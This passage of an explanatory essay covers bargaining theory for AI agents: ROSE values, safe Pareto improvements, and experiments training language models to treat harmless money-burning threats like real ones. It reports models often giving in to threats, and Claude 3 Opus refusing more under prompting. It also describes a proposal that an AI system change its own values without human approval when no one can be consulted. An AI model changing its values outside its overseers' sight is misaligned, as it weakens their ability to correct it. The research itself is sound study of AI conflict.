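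One reader doubted that these payments are a flaw, arguing that if someone finds an action that would make him $10 better off, it is reasonable for others to pay him $10 not to take it. That is true of the neighbour who likes loud music, because he gives up something he would have enjoyed, but not of Alice, who gives up nothing because her policy is worth $1,000 to her only if Bob pays.

### The baker's price

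Another reader imagined a baker who has already baked bread and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. Throwing it away gains him nothing, so under the ROSE value she owes him one cent. The reader then supposed that the baker phones her before baking and says the ingredients cost $1. If she is sure to want the bread, she would commit to paying $1.01. If there is only an even chance she will want it, she could commit to paying $2.02 when she does. Either way, the baker expects a profit of one cent.

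By the surplus test, the baker is only bargaining over the surplus when he withholds his bread, not making a threat, because the customer is no worse off than if the baker did not exist. Used this way, the ROSE value removes the bargaining power that comes from being able to withhold a benefit as well as from being able to do harm.

He does better if he can make the sale conditional. Suppose the bread is worth $4 to the customer and he can choose to hand it over only if she pays $4. He gets $4 if he goes first and nothing if she does, so his ROSE value is $2. Similarly, Diffractor finds that the price is $9 when a seller values a widget at $5, a buyer values it at $13, and both must agree to the sale.

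But the same step gave Alice $500. The rule gives both the baker and Alice half of what they ask for if it counts conditional policies as actions, and gives neither of them anything worth having if it doesn't. One reader wrote in a review that conditional threats are hard to distinguish from conditional bonuses. To pay the baker and not Alice, a rule would have to compare the outcome of each refusal with what would have happened without any interaction, as the surplus test does.

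### More than one answer

The ROSE value can still apply to agents who cannot pay each other if one invents a currency for each efficient deal. The currency's exchange rate is the rate at which one agent's payoff can be traded for the other's at that deal. A deal is a ROSE point if the rule, applied in that currency, selects the same deal.

A worse disagreement point changes a ROSE point only if it lets someone ask for more. Diffractor's example is two people who have settled on a deal and then learn that sharks will eat them if they disagree. They should keep the deal, unless the option of walking away had limited what one of them could ask for. In the makers' case without money, the proposer can demand at most 10.9 units from a target that can walk away with 1. If the target would be harmed without a deal, the proposer can demand 11, the most that two makers can produce for it.

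Every ROSE point is also at least as good for both players as a coin toss in which the winner picks the outcome and the loser can walk away. But some bargaining problems have several ROSE points, so two players who accept the rule may still disagree about which to choose. Diffractor has not proved that games without money always have a ROSE point.

Diffractor suggests bargaining over which ROSE point to choose, applying the same rule to that choice, and repeating. Each round should improve what the players can fall back on, until they are arguing over very little. A reader objected that one obstinate player could still threaten everything to avoid losing that small amount. Diffractor replied that the others can at least make sure such a player gains nothing from the threat. Diffractor had not proved that the process works.

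Diffractor later reported a new candidate that seemed to avoid the problem of conditional threats, but then found that it didn't. Diffractor says a second candidate provably avoids the problem, but it needed a lot more work.

### Making failure less harmful

Another approach is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. It aims to make failed bargaining less harmful while everyone keeps making the same demands, and it does not try to decide which proposals are threats.

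The post *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives the example of two countries disputing a territory worth 100 units. They can divide it in any way, but if they make incompatible demands they go to war, which costs each country 50 units on average. They could agree in advance to replace the war with a lottery that gives each country the same chance of winning the territory as a war would. The agreement changes nothing if talks succeed, and it spares both countries the cost of fighting if talks fail.

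An agent might not want to agree to make failed bargaining less harmful, because the other side could then become more aggressive. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study agents that commit through computer programs that can read each other. They construct strategies that each agent has reason to adopt on its own, even if the agents don't agree on what is fair. If all of them do, each gets at least what it would get from its least favourite efficient deal. The result requires that the agents commit independently and can verify each other's programs. It also assumes, roughly, that they don't expect others to bargain harder against agents that use such strategies.

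This guarantee does little for the target of a threat, because the target's least favourite efficient deal is to give up everything. For the makers, it would raise the target's result after a failed threat from −19 to at least 0. The target would also get 0 by working for nothing, and it could make 1 unit alone. Bob already gets nothing if he refuses, so the guarantee would not help him.

A surrogate goal can do more for Bob. Suppose he delegates his decisions to an agent that responds to a threat to burn $490 exactly as it would to Alice's threat to press her button, which costs her $500. Alice then prefers to threaten to burn money, because she is just as likely to get her $1,000 and loses $10 less if the agent refuses. If it does refuse, Bob still has his $10,000. Threats become only slightly more attractive to Alice, since the chance of payment she needs to break even falls from 33.3%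 to 32.9%.

But Bob still loses $1,000 whenever his agent gives in. The surrogate goal gives Alice's threat the same weight as before and changes only what happens if the threat fails, so Bob doesn't have to decide whether her demand is extortion or a hard bargain. Oesterheld and colleagues count this as an advantage, and add that a surrogate goal does not harm the other player, whereas a commitment never to give in might.

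### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents built on language models treat the two kinds of threat alike. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. Each scenario has three versions. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the first version, the company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about him if he refuses. In the second, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. In the third, it makes a pointless threat, such as spending the money baking pineapple pizzas.

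The models needed careful instructions even before the researchers added a surrogate goal. Some never gave in to threats, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to ignore harmless threats and give in to highly effective ones. They sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often each model gave in.

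They compared four methods:

- Prompting. The instructions explain the surrogate goal and ask the model to adopt it.
- Fine-tuning. Further training teaches the model to respond to burning threats as it responds to ordinary ones.
- Three steps. The model checks for a burning threat, rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate context.
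- Three steps with fine-tuning. This is the same, except that further training prepares a model for the rewriting step.

The separate contexts matter because a model might be less likely to give in if its context showed that the original threat was harmless. In the last step, the model is given only an ordinary threat.

The researchers also checked for side effects. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to see whether the models would now make a special effort to save it.

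| Method | Match between responses to burning threats and ordinary threats | Approximate change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | Over 10% |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | 1–5% at most |

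The researchers favour the three-step method overall, and it also had little or no effect on tests of general ability. Prompting sharply lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because it refused more often, but not GPT-4's. The older GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

All these models are far weaker than current ones, so the exact figures matter less than the ranking of the methods. The experiments also tested only whether each model gave in to a threat. No opponent chose which threat to make, so it remains open whether real threateners would switch to the harmless kind.

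The experiments did not test whether models can tell threats from trades. The first of the three steps involves recognising a threat, but the model only has to check whether someone is threatening to burn their own banknotes. The general instructions don't use a baseline either. Their examples of threats worth giving in to include a kidnapper demanding a ransom and an employee who will leave for a competitor unless she gets a raise.

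### Keeping the option open

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without prompting, but worries that the systems or their developers might rule them out by mistake. For example, a company might forbid its AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a conflict left no humans to consult, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The company could avoid this by making an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone.

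Under its 2026 agenda, the Center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. It will also study when agents have reason to accept these improvements, and use the results to persuade AI companies not to rule them out. Finally, it wants to prepare for AI systems to do more of the research, although it has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

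The agenda also discusses the worry that agents will demand more if failed bargaining does less harm. An agent with a surrogate goal might bargain recklessly if it has nothing to lose from a failed threat, so other parties may insist that its demands stay the same as they would have been without the surrogate goal.

The agenda distinguishes two versions of this condition. The first requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the improvement. The second requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the other side would refuse, meets the first version but not the second. The Center has not settled which version other parties would require, so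 even an approach that does not use the no-interaction outcome has to work out what an agent would have done in circumstances that never arose.
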